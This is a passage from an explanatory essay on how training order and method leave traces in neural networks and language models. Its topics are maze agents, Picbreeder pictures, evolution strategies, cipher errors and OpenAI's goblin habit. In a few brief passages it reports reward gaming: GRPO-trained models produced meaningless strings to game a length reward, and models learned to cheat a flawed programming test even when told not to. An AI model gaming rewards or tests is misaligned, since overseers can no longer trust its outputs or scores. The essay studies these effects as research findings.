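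Existing preferences also limited how much agents came to value new features. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on the red cross. The second stage of training mainly strengthened the first agent's preference for red. The learning curves help explain why. Many agents did badly just after the goal changed and then recovered, but some showed no drop because the new goal had a feature they already pursued. An agent that already goes to red objects will reach a red cross without learning anything about crosses.

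Another possible explanation is that early training makes a network worse at learning anything new. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that agents can overfit their first experiences so badly that later learning suffers. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes more recent work that looks for measurable causes, such as units that have stopped responding. A general loss of learning ability may have contributed in the mazes, but it should hold back new preferences whatever the first goal was, and Brown and Young found much weaker new preferences when the two goals shared a feature than when they did not.

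### Predicting preferences from the training history

To predict an agent's preferences from its training alone, Brown and Young developed a method called latent policy gradients. It ignores the network's millions of weights and simulates how training would change just ten numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes in the tests. An object's value is

*v* = φ · *S***w**

Here **w** holds the ten numbers, and φ is a list with a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for the others. *S* is a table that controls how quickly training changes each feature's value and how much it affects other features. When the only alternative is reaching nothing, the predicted chance that the agent reaches the object is e^*v*/(1 + e^*v*).

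The simulation adjusts **w** in small steps to make reaching the goal more probable. An added term, with strength τ, favours some randomness, and because of it the goal's value settles at 1/τ instead of growing for ever. If there is no distractor, a complete training stage changes the numbers to

**w**′ = **w** + [(1/τ − *v*) / ‖*S*ᵀφ‖²] *S*ᵀφ

The numerator is the goal's shortfall, which is its target value 1/τ minus its value before the stage. The rest of the formula divides this shortfall among the features, giving more to the salient ones. Geometrically, this is a projection, meaning that training ends at the setting closest to where it started among those that give the goal its target value.

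Suppose all features are equally salient and do not affect each other, all values start at 0, and the target is 4. An agent first trains on a red cross. The shortfall of 4 is split equally, so red and cross each rise to 2. The agent then trains on a red diamond. Because red is already worth 2, the shortfall is only 2, and red and diamond each gain 1. The final values are red 3, cross 2 and diamond 1.

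A black cross is worth 2 to this agent and a black diamond is worth 1. In the mazes where it reaches one of them, it chooses the cross with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%, although its most recent goal included diamonds. If it had trained on the red diamond alone, it would choose the diamond about 88% of the time.

The table compares four training histories. Its last column shows the result of repeating the calculation with the salience, starting values and target that Brown and Young fitted to all their agents. The fitted target is only about 1.43.

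| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond | Chooses black cross over black diamond | Same, with fitted values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2 | 2 | 0 | 88% | 91% |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 3 | 2 | 1 | 73% | 73% |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 3 | 1 | 2 | 27% | 39% |
| Red diamond only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 12% | 19% |

The model predicts these choices; they were not measured. With either set of values, reversing the order of training reverses the predicted preference. The model also predicts that an agent trained on the red cross and then the red diamond will prefer the red cross, worth 5, to the red diamond, worth 4, whereas an observer who knew only the agent's latest training would expect the opposite.

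If the goals are a blue diamond and a red cross, the training order makes no difference in the simple example. Neither stage affects the other's features, and all four features end up at 2. This agrees with the experiments, in which order had strong effects only when the goals shared a feature.

The arithmetic resembles a 1972 model of animal learning by Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, which helped inspire the method. In their model, an animal learns from the difference between the reward it expects and the reward it gets. If a light already leads it to expect food, it learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light. The red diamond agent learns little about crosses for the same reason.

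In the model, simulated training with a distractor present lowers the value of the distractor's features, and lowers it more if the agent is likely to go to the distractor. Putting the first goal into the second stage's mazes as a distractor should therefore weaken the agent's old preference for it, much as moving a few coins helped in CoinRun.

### One seed for each agent

Brown and Young used one network design, one training algorithm, one kind of maze and at most two stages, so we can't tell from their results whether another algorithm would have left different preferences. They also model an object's value as the sum of the values of its features, which suits objects made of a colour and a shape but may not suit more complicated goals.

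Brown and Young also trained each agent from only one random seed, the number that determines the network's initial weights and the mazes it is given. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) shows why this matters. It follows up a test by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour seemed to count for more than shape, the reverse of Brown and Young's finding.

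Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze. When they replaced the red line in the test with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others with the same training but a different random seed preferred the gem. Much of this difference came from how the agents detected yellow, although those that preferred the line seemed to care about shape. On a screen, yellow is a mixture of red and green light. An agent that had learned to look for the green part could treat a green line as its goal, and which part it learned to look for was largely a matter of chance.

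Of 512 agents trained from different random seeds to reach a white line, only one both remained highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

Brown and Young trained only one seed for each combination of goals, but argue that the many combinations partly make up for this. That is reasonable for averages over many agents, such as the finding that early preferences persist. The argument is weaker for individual agents, such as the one trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross, which might have turned out differently with another seed. The comparison with earlier mazes also does not support a general rule that networks prefer shape to colour.

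### How much the order matters

Brown and Young compared their model with simpler versions to test which parts of the training history matter. The table gives the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between predicted and actual choices, so lower values mean better predictions. In the second test, they fitted the models only to agents with one stage of training, then used them to predict the choices of agents with two stages.

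| What the model uses | All agents | Two-stage agents, predicted from one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| All goals and their order | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| All goals, ignoring order | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Last goal only | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Nothing (equal probabilities) | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The version that uses only the last goal does much worse than the full model, so the agents were not just pursuing their most recent training goal. But adding the earlier goals without their order closes 96% of that gap in the first test and 79% in the second.

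This is a problem for claims of strong path dependence. The forum post *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* defines path dependence as high when small changes to training can greatly alter how a model behaves in new conditions. It argues that early interventions could then be powerful, and that to understand a model's goals we should consider what it looks like at each stage of training. For most of Brown and Young's agents, an unordered list of the goals would have been nearly as useful as the full sequence.

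The average understates the effect of order where it occurs, because only 40 of the 108 agents trained without distractors had two different goals that shared a feature. Order could make little difference to the other 68. Brown and Young also suggest that their model may not fully capture the effects of order. If so, a better model would show a larger advantage over the version that ignores order.

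The results therefore support a weaker kind of path dependence. Earlier goals continue to influence an agent after training has moved on to new ones, and when two goals overlap, the order in which they were trained can determine which the agent prefers. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger considered high and low path dependence as separate scenarios because the evidence did not settle which was closer to the truth, and these maze agents fall somewhere between the two.

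We should expect training order to have some effect on any neural network. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) explains that training on batch A and then batch B generally produces different weights from training on B and then A, because the update from the first batch changes the gradient computed on the second. This matters for inferring goals only if the different weights also lead to different choices.

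### Order effects in language models

Language models also train in stages, first on a huge body of text, then on examples of good answers, and often on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added documents about AI systems behaving well to the first stage, where they made up about 1% of the text. After the same later training, and with a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on these documents chose the misaligned option in 9% of test questions, compared with 34% for a model trained without them.

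That looks like the persistence seen in the mazes, but a model trained on documents about AI systems behaving badly also ended up choosing the misaligned option less often than the standard model did. Early training material can have a lasting influence on a model even if the model doesn't keep the behaviour the material describes.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) studied the later stages of training. Training on example answers quickly set the views that models expressed on topics such as immigration. Training on pairs of better and worse answers rarely changed those views, because both answers in standard datasets usually express similar values. The views did shift when the paired answers expressed sharply different values. The second stage of the maze training likewise left the agents' old preferences in place because nothing in it selected against them.

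Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) ran the most direct test of training order in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They continued training two copies of a partly trained model on the same two bodies of text, one general and one about handling harmful requests. One copy was trained on the safety text last and the other was trained on it first. Both were then trained on the same example answers, including refusals, and after that on the same pairs of answers, which made both refuse less often. On three sets of harmful requests, the refusal rate fell by an average of 21 percentage points in the copy trained on the safety text last and 36 in the other.

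The more recent text had the greater influence here, so the maze results don't establish that the earliest training always has the most influence. The effect also nearly disappeared when the added text was a tiny fraction of the earlier training, and the protected models refused more harmless requests too. The main experiment compared models whose earlier training had ended on either safety text or ordinary web text. The two refused about equally often until the last stage of training began, so testing their behaviour at that point would not have shown that one would lose its refusals faster.

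Predicting such effects is harder for language models than for maze agents. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on one value at a time and measured how their adherence to other values changed. Comparisons of the values' written descriptions barely predicted these changes, with a correlation of 0.05. Comparisons of the models' activations for answers that supported or opposed each value raised the correlation to 0.45, while the highest possible for a method of this kind was about 0.89.

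## Identical pictures from differently trained networks

The maze agents' training histories showed in their choices, but an observer has a harder problem when two systems behave identically after different kinds of training. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studies such a case with pairs of small networks that draw the same picture.

### Two networks that draw one skull

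Each network draws a single picture. It takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre, and outputs that pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the whole picture, so the picture is a complete record of the network's behaviour. Colouring each pixel by the activation of one unit inside the network likewise shows what that unit computes.

The first network of each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures, chose one or more as parents, and got a new batch made by randomly altering the networks that generated the parents. The networks started small and occasionally gained units and connections. Visitors could publish a picture for others to continue from, and the site set no target. People found thousands of pictures this way, including a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

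Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent to train networks to copy these three pictures. They first rewrote each evolved network in a standard layered form that performs the same computation, because gradient descent had got stuck on the skull network's original, irregular wiring. They then replaced the evolved weights with random ones and trained for 100,000 steps. The copies looked the same as the originals.

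The two networks are very different inside. The evolved skull network forms a symmetrical pattern in its early layers and builds on it, with separate units for features such as the eyes and mouth. It uses only 24 distinct patterns. The copy uses far more, many of them irregular patches, and its left and right halves do not match until the final layer.

### Changing one weight at a time

The researchers also varied single weights and redrew the pictures. In the evolved skull network, one weight changed how wide the mouth opened and another made an eye wink. In the evolved apple network, one weight swung the stem without changing the rest of the picture. In the copies, changing a weight usually distorted the picture and broke its symmetry, and weights that changed the apple's size also changed its stem.

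A small example shows how the same output can respond so differently. Here are two ways to compute twice the absolute value of *x*:

- *y* = *a*|*x*|, with *a* = 2
- *y* = *b* max(*x*, 0) + *c* max(−*x*, 0), with *b* = *c* = 2

The two networks give the same output for every *x*. Raising *a* to 3 in the first makes both sides of the graph steeper, while raising *b* to 3 in the second steepens only the right side. Suppose the correct slope changes to 3 on both sides, and further training uses examples only from the right. The first network will also be correct on the left, without further examples from that side, while the second will still use the old slope there. But if the correct slope has changed only on the right, the first network will be wrong on the left. So sharing parameters between cases helps with new cases when the same rule applies to them.

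Kumar and colleagues call a representation fractured if it handles one regularity with several disconnected pieces, and entangled if features that should be independent affect each other. They hypothesise that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce both faults, perhaps even in large models. Fracture could harm generalisation because the network must learn each piece from separate examples. With plenty of data it can get every piece right, but where data are scarce it may fail to apply a principle it applies correctly elsewhere.

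Kumar and colleagues' evidence from language models includes a counting question. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts, but was wrong all three times when given the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. They acknowledge that this could mean the separate pieces had merged, or only that more training data had covered the gap.

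### How far the pictures can be trusted as evidence

The paper studies only tiny networks and three pictures, and it does not claim to prove that large models have the same fault. The drawing task also does not test generalisation, because training covered every pixel of the picture and left no unfamiliar inputs on which the copy could fail. Varying the weights is more informative about how the networks might respond to further training.

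Kumar and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. One was that the copy was well organised, but in combinations of units instead of single ones. The main combinations were only slightly more orderly, and changing weights in random combinations still distorted the copy's skull. Networks built from more conventional units had the same irregular patterns. The paper shows selected sweeps, but the researchers published the full set.

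The cause of the difference is less clear. Breeding differed from gradient descent in several ways, since the networks grew from small ones and people chose the parents without having to aim for a skull. Symmetry appeared early in the skull's ancestry, before anything resembling a face, and later pictures inherited it. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment that used the same kind of evolutionary algorithm but gave it Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets. The resulting networks had many more units and connections than the originals. The fixed target may therefore matter more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent.

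Gradient descent can also produce more orderly networks. In *Are UFOs Real?*, a follow-up that shares two authors with the original paper, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the first network's activations. They penalised the first network when the reconstruction was poor, which favours regular patterns. The network trained with this penalty drew a nearly identical butterfly, and its activations were visibly more regular.

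They then tested the penalty on a small transformer learning division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around at 97. In a typical run without the penalty, the transformer solved at least 99% of its training problems within 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 steps to do as well on problems it had not seen. With the penalty, the median run reached 99% on unseen problems in about a twelfth as many steps. This is better evidence about generalisation than the butterfly, because the test problems were new. It does not show that the regular patterns caused the improvement, since the penalty could have helped in some other way.

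### Gradient descent as approximate random sampling

Other research suggests that the training method matters little. Imagine setting all of a network's weights at random, again and again, and keeping only the networks that fit the training data *S* perfectly. The probability that a kept network computes a particular function *f* that fits the data is

P(*f* | *S*) = P(*f*) / P(*S*)

where P(*f*) is the share of random weight settings that compute *f*, and P(*S*) is the share that fit the training data. A function that many weight settings produce is therefore likely to turn up. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested whether gradient descent favours the same functions.

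In their main experiment, they trained networks on 10,000 images of handwritten digits to tell even from odd. Random sampling would have taken far too long, so they estimated its results with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches infinitely wide networks. They drew a million samples from each method and treated two networks as computing the same function if both gave the same labels to 100 test images.

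Those images can be labelled in about 1.3 × 10³⁰ ways, but the same few tens of labellings accounted for 90% of the probability under each method. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples made up 97.70% of the results from gradient descent and 99.96% of those from random sampling. For images like these, the network's design and the training data seem to determine most of the result.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, point out that an infinitely wide network is not a reliable guide to a finite one. They studied networks whose weights could only be −1 or 1, and estimated how many of the weight settings that fit the training data reach each level of accuracy on test images. The table compares the most common accuracy among those settings with the accuracy that gradient descent reached, for one network design that learned to recognise all ten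 digits.

| Training images | Randomly sampled networks | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |

Gradient descent did much better with little data, but its lead fell from 30 points to 13.5 as the data grew. The lead also generally shrank for their other designs and for images of clothing. Mingard and colleagues used far more images, so the results may be compatible, though networks restricted to two weight values are unusual. Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that, in a simplified model of neural networks, random guessing generalises worse as networks get wider and better as they get deeper.

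### The same function with different insides

Mingard and colleagues' result does not conflict with the pictures, because a list of 100 labels does not show how a network arrived at them. Judged similarly, by output alone, the two skull networks compute the same function. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can match in everything observed and still respond differently to an intervention.

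The two studies also compare gradient descent with different methods, one with random sampling and the other with breeding by people on Picbreeder. Far more weight settings may draw the skull in a disorganised way than in an orderly one. If so, random sampling would nearly always find a disorganised network, as gradient descent did, and the Picbreeder network would be a rare exception that people reached by breeding from simpler symmetrical pictures. This would explain both results, but neither study tests it.

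Agreement on 100 ordinary images also doesn't rule out differences on other inputs. Two Go networks could evaluate 100 ordinary positions the same way and a ring of stones differently. Mingard and colleagues' result is therefore a reason to expect similar behaviour within the training distribution, but a much weaker reason to expect it outside that distribution.

### Evolution strategies and reinforcement learning

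Language models allow a comparison of training methods on a larger scale. Evolution strategies adjust a model without calculating gradients. In the version that Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied to models with billions of weights, each round makes 30 copies of the model and adds different random noise to all the weights of each copy. The copies attempt some tasks and receive rewards. The original weights then change by

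Δθ = (α/*N*) Σ *Z*ᵢ **ε**ᵢ

where *N* is the number of copies, **ε**ᵢ is the noise added to copy *i*, *Z*ᵢ is how far its reward was above or below average, and α sets the size of the step. Noise that came with high rewards therefore has a lasting influence on the model.

Qiu and colleagues compared evolution strategies with GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers from one model and uses gradient descent to make the better ones more probable. On Countdown, a puzzle in which given numbers must be combined to reach a target, evolution strategies raised one small model's accuracy from 0.7% to 37.3%, while GRPO raised it to at most 14.8%. With the same model, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, got 53.0% using evolution strategies and 56.4% using GRPO. The ranking evidently depends on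 how researchers set up each method, so comparisons between models that earned similar rewards are more useful.

In one such comparison, Qiu and colleagues used GRPO and evolution strategies to train a model to answer concisely, rewarding it only for how close its answer's length was to that of a short correct answer. With GRPO, the model sometimes gamed the reward by producing short strings of meaningless symbols, unless the researchers added a large enough penalty for departing from the original model. The model trained with evolution strategies earned about the same reward without any penalty and did not produce such answers.

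Qiu and colleagues suggest that this is because evolution strategies favour weights whose near neighbours also score well, so a trick that stops working when the weights change slightly would get little reward. They also note that GRPO samples every word at random, which gives it many chances to find a trick. The explanation is plausible, but they tested only one model on this task, with four runs per setting, and the Countdown results show how much the details of GRPO can matter. Still, both methods used the same reward, so the reward alone cannot explain why only one of them led to nonsense.

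Training with evolution strategies can make a model forget earlier abilities. Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown and repeatedly tested it on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages. With evolution strategies, Countdown accuracy was close to its peak after about 200 rounds, but the HellaSwag score kept falling, to about 10% below its best. With GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed stable. HellaSwag was their only test of earlier abilities.

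In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained a model on four tasks in turn. When they trained separate models on each task for comparison, the methods' scores were within seven percentage points of each other. The table shows how the model had changed after all four tasks.

| Change from the original model | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Overall size of the weight change | 173.0 | 1.84 |
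| Share of weights almost unchanged | 2.1% | 87.7% |
| Score on a general-knowledge test | −3.7 points | +0.8 points |
| Score on a test of following instructions | +2.2 points | −1.3 points |

The two weight changes were almost at right angles, yet models with weights partway between those of the two trained models performed about as well as either. Weights can therefore differ a lot without much difference in behaviour on the trained tasks.

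Most of the weight change from evolution strategies seems to be random drift. Many directions in which the weights can move hardly affect the reward, so nothing pulls the weights back when noise pushes them that way. Hoy and colleagues calculate that after *T* rounds, the drift in a model with *d* weights should have a size of about

α √(*dT*/*N*)

The model had about 4 billion weights, with α = 0.00075 and *N* = 30. After 100 rounds on the first task, the formula gives 87, and the measured change was 87.3. After 400 rounds, it gives 173, which also matches the measurement.

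The drift is a trace of selection, because the tasks do not explain it and GRPO produces much less of it. It is consistent with Whitelam and colleagues' proof that selecting small random mutations amounts to gradient descent plus noise, because 30 copies are far too few to average out the noise across 4 billion weights. By the formula, a hundred times as many copies would make the drift ten times smaller, so its size depends on how the researchers run the method as well as which method they choose.

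## Language models: next-word prediction and the goblin habit

Someone reading a language model's output cannot see random drift in its weights, but can see other traces of selection. Researchers know the cause of at least two. One is a weakness at decoding improbable text, which a research team predicted from the way language models learn. The other is a habit of mentioning goblins, which OpenAI traced to one of its rewards.

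### Predicting errors from the training task

Most of a language model's training is next-word prediction. The model reads the start of a passage, usually from the internet, and gives a probability to each possible next word. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to make the actual next word more probable. People later use the model for other tasks, such as arithmetic or programming.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, argued that a language model's original task, next-word prediction, should affect how well it does other tasks, much as a spine that evolved for walking on four legs gives people back pain. Biologists reason similarly about animals. Clark's nutcrackers store thousands of seeds a year and have to find them again, so we would expect them to have good spatial memory. They do better on memory tests than scrub jays, which rely much less on stored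 seeds.

The team predicted that a model would do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even if the task has nothing to do with probability. By Bayes' rule, the most probable output for a given input is the one that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor measures how well an output fits the input. The second is the output's prior probability, or how likely that text is before we consider the input. If a task has only one right answer, the first factor should be zero for every other answer, so the second should make no difference. But networks rarely learn a rule perfectly, and when several answers seem to fit, the prior probability can determine which one the network gives. A model's errors can follow this pattern even if it doesn't do the calculation explicitly.

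A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "owl" becomes "bjy" and "own" becomes "bja". Suppose a model has to decode a sentence that ends "a bridge of their bjy". It estimates that the letters fit "owl" 50 times as well as "own", but that "own" is 1,000 times as likely to end such a sentence, so it favours "own" by 20 to 1. These numbers are invented, but the sentence comes from the team's tests, and GPT-4 did write "own". It also changed "otters" to "others" and "a very beige responsibility" to "a very big responsibility".

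In the main cipher experiment, the probable answers were 100 sentences from a news site. The team made a second set by replacing some words with unlikely ones of the same length, and a third by shuffling the words of the second. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the news sentences but only 13% of the shuffled ones. In another task, putting reversed lists of words back in order, it got 97% right when the answer was a probable sentence and 53% when it was improbable.

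The researchers also predicted that models would do better on tasks that are common in internet text than on equally simple tasks that are rare. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on several such pairs of tasks.

| Task | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Shift of 3: 76% | Shift of 2: 2% |
| Form a word from a list | First letters: 76% | Second letters: 3% |
| Multiply and add | Celsius to Fahrenheit: 33% | A similar formula with no special use: 0% |
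| Sort words | Alphabetical: 80% | Reverse alphabetical: 32% |
| Sort numbers | Ascending: 82% | Descending: 80% |

The last pair is a useful comparison because web pages mention ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 did about equally well on both. Difficulty cannot explain the cipher results either, since a shift of 2 takes less counting than a shift of 3. Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and many writers on ciphers follow his example. For shifts it could barely decode, GPT-4 sometimes produced famous text instead. For example, given an enciphered sentence about a university professor, it wrote the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy.

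These are traces in competence. Different training text would have made different ciphers easy, and the aim of decoding a message does not explain why "an otter" should be harder to decode than "other people". An observer might think that GPT-4 deliberately changed "owl" to "own" to correct an apparent typo. One way to check would be to have the model decode the message letter by letter. If it was correcting a typo, it should still write "own" once it can decode the letters reliably. If it had failed to decode them, it should now write "owl".

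### What changed in later models

GPT-4 had to answer these tests without working through the problem first. By contrast, OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, had been rewarded in training for solving problems by writing out intermediate steps. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the same team, found that o1 decoded 92% of the most probable sentences and 47% of the least probable. It did much better than GPT-4 on both, but the gap between probable and improbable sentences was no smaller.

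How common a task was had less effect on o1, which scored about the same on the common and rare versions in the original pairs. The difference returned on harder versions of some tasks, such as sorting words that all began with *i*. It also appeared in the amount of text o1 generated before answering, even when accuracy was nearly equal. The model formed words from first letters with 100% accuracy and from second letters with 99.9%, but generated far more intermediate text when using second letters.

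According to the formula, prior probability matters most when a model is uncertain, so the effect should shrink as models improve. If the model in the earlier example rated "owl" a million times as good a fit for the letters as "own", it would favour "owl" by 1,000 to 1, even though the resulting sentence is improbable.

Results from 2025 tests are mixed. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) includes an answer from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without o1's reasoning training. Asked to decode "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3, GPT-4o described the method correctly and correctly decoded the second word as "zlmqwe". The first word should have been "rakibo", but GPT-4o wrote "ranker", a real English word. This is only one answer, but the error is the kind we would expect if the 2023 argument is right.

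*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) compared models on Atbash, a cipher that swaps A with Z, B with Y and so on. Atbash appears less often in training text than shift ciphers do. The reasoning model o4-mini did much better on it than GPT-4o, which suggests that reasoning training helps with rarer tasks. But Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no such training, did better still, so other differences between models matter too.

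By 2026, models were far more capable, and researchers were now arguing about how they reason. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), published two months after an OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics, describes the dispute. Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies AI planning at Arizona State University, suspects that reasoning models still work largely by approximate retrieval from their training text, and that the intermediate steps make a good answer more likely to come up. Apple researchers had made a related criticism after finding that reasoning models suddenly failed on harder versions of simple puzzles. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects that criticism. He attributes the failures to a quirk in the training of older models and says that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem.

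Neither position establishes how much the probability of an answer affects current models. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) describes a cleaner way to measure a model's built-in preferences. The method prompts small models to identify which of 26 possible shifts produced a string of random letters. Since the string gives no reason to prefer any shift, a consistent preference must come from the model.

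### How a playful style came to favour goblins

The cause of the goblin habit was harder to find. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed it using "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words in a check of its verbal habits. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%.

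An increase in how often a model uses a word does not show that the word is out of place. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression that is only weakly connected to what the conversation needs, and notes that identifying one takes repeated observations in comparable contexts. When OpenAI later checked the words for other creatures, it classed "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics too, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

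After GPT-5.4 came out, mentions of the creatures became even more common, and the company found that they were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy's system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the conversation, told the model to be a playful mentor and to undercut pretension with playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

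The prompt could explain some of this, since goblins suit a playful style. To see whether training had added to it, OpenAI compared outputs with and without "goblin" or "gremlin" that the model had produced for the same task during reinforcement learning. The reward for the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. Nobody had intended to reward goblins, but training could turn even a small preference in the reward into a frequent habit.

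A reward can only strengthen words that a model already sometimes uses. Ace Linguist (2026), a language blog, traces the goblins and gremlins in its author's old chats to the arrival of GPT-4o, well before GPT-5.1. OpenAI also says the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1. The blog's author first thought the words were a deliberate imitation of humour on Tumblr, a social network where people jokingly call themselves goblins. The model may therefore have picked up the metaphor from internet text, and the Nerdy reward may then have made it more frequent.

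### The spread to other conversations

The reward applied only to training with the Nerdy prompt, but the creatures also appeared without it. OpenAI tracked mentions with and without the prompt during training and found that both rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions rose from 10% to 20% of outputs with the prompt, they might rise from 0.1% to 0.2% without it. The same network produces both kinds of output, so a change in its weights that makes goblins more likely under one prompt can make them more likely under others.

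A controlled experiment on small open models shows that a habit doesn't always spread like this. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on example answers that mentioned goblins. Some of this training used a system prompt that gave the model a persona, or character, and some used no system prompt. The table shows how often the models then mentioned goblins.

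| Training on goblin answers | With the persona prompt used in training | With other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| No system prompt, then persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training only with a persona prompt kept the habit almost entirely within that persona. But when the model had already learned the habit without a system prompt, the same persona training raised mentions under other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models have a default persona that influences all the others, so a new behaviour spreads widely if training changes the default but tends to stay within the trained persona if that persona is very different. As evidence, they found that the closer a prompt's activations were to the default persona's before training, the more widely the new behaviour usually spread.

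One of their prompts was the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. After training with this prompt alone, the model mentioned goblins at a rate 61.9 percentage points higher under it than under other prompts. So a nerdy persona does not by itself make a habit spread to other prompts, and something else in OpenAI's training must have contributed.

It may matter that OpenAI used rewards, whereas this experiment used example answers. When Zhao and colleagues instead used rewards to train a model on programming problems with a flawed automatic test, it learned to cheat the test. It did so in 49.8% of its answers under the training prompt and in 42% to 55% under three other prompts, including one that told it not to cheat. This fits OpenAI's observation, though cheating on a test is a different behaviour from mentioning goblins, and the prompts also differed.

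A habit can spread further when developers use a model's answers as examples in later training, as they often do. If the Nerdy reward makes mentions of goblins more common, some of those answers will contain them, and training on those answers makes the mentions more common still, even without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the data used to train GPT-5.5.

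This helps to explain why removing the personality did not remove the habit. OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned creatures less often. The company also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Although GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4.

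OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, as a stopgap. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. The instruction changes what the model writes in Codex but does not change its weights.

### Working forwards and working backwards

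McCoy and colleagues started from the training task and predicted the errors it should cause. They did not need access to GPT-4's weights or training data, and estimated how common each task was from a public collection of web pages. Their predictions were testable, and one would have failed if GPT-4 had decoded shuffled sentences as well as ordinary ones.

OpenAI needed the training outputs and their reward scores to trace the habit back to its cause. Someone who had read only the Nerdy prompt could have predicted playful language but probably not goblins. Outsiders had to guess, and *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a forum post, collected some of their theories the day after a user drew attention to the Codex instruction. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that a few of the people rating answers had liked goblin imagery and that training had exaggerated their preference. Another commenter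 thought goblins gave the model a safe way to reason about its own tendency to cheat. Alexander was closest, although OpenAI attributes the habit to the reward for one personality and does not mention individual raters.

An explanation found by working backwards from a habit needs a further check, because a search through enough rewards will probably find one that matches by chance. OpenAI has more than a single match, since the clustering under Nerdy, the reward scores and the rise during training all support its explanation. But the company did not publish how much higher the scores were, and in nearly a quarter of the datasets the reward did not favour creatures. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered the data at the same time, so a later drop in goblin mentions would not show which change was responsible. Training two copies of a model that differed only in the Nerdy reward would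 show whether that reward caused the habit.

### Did the model like goblins?

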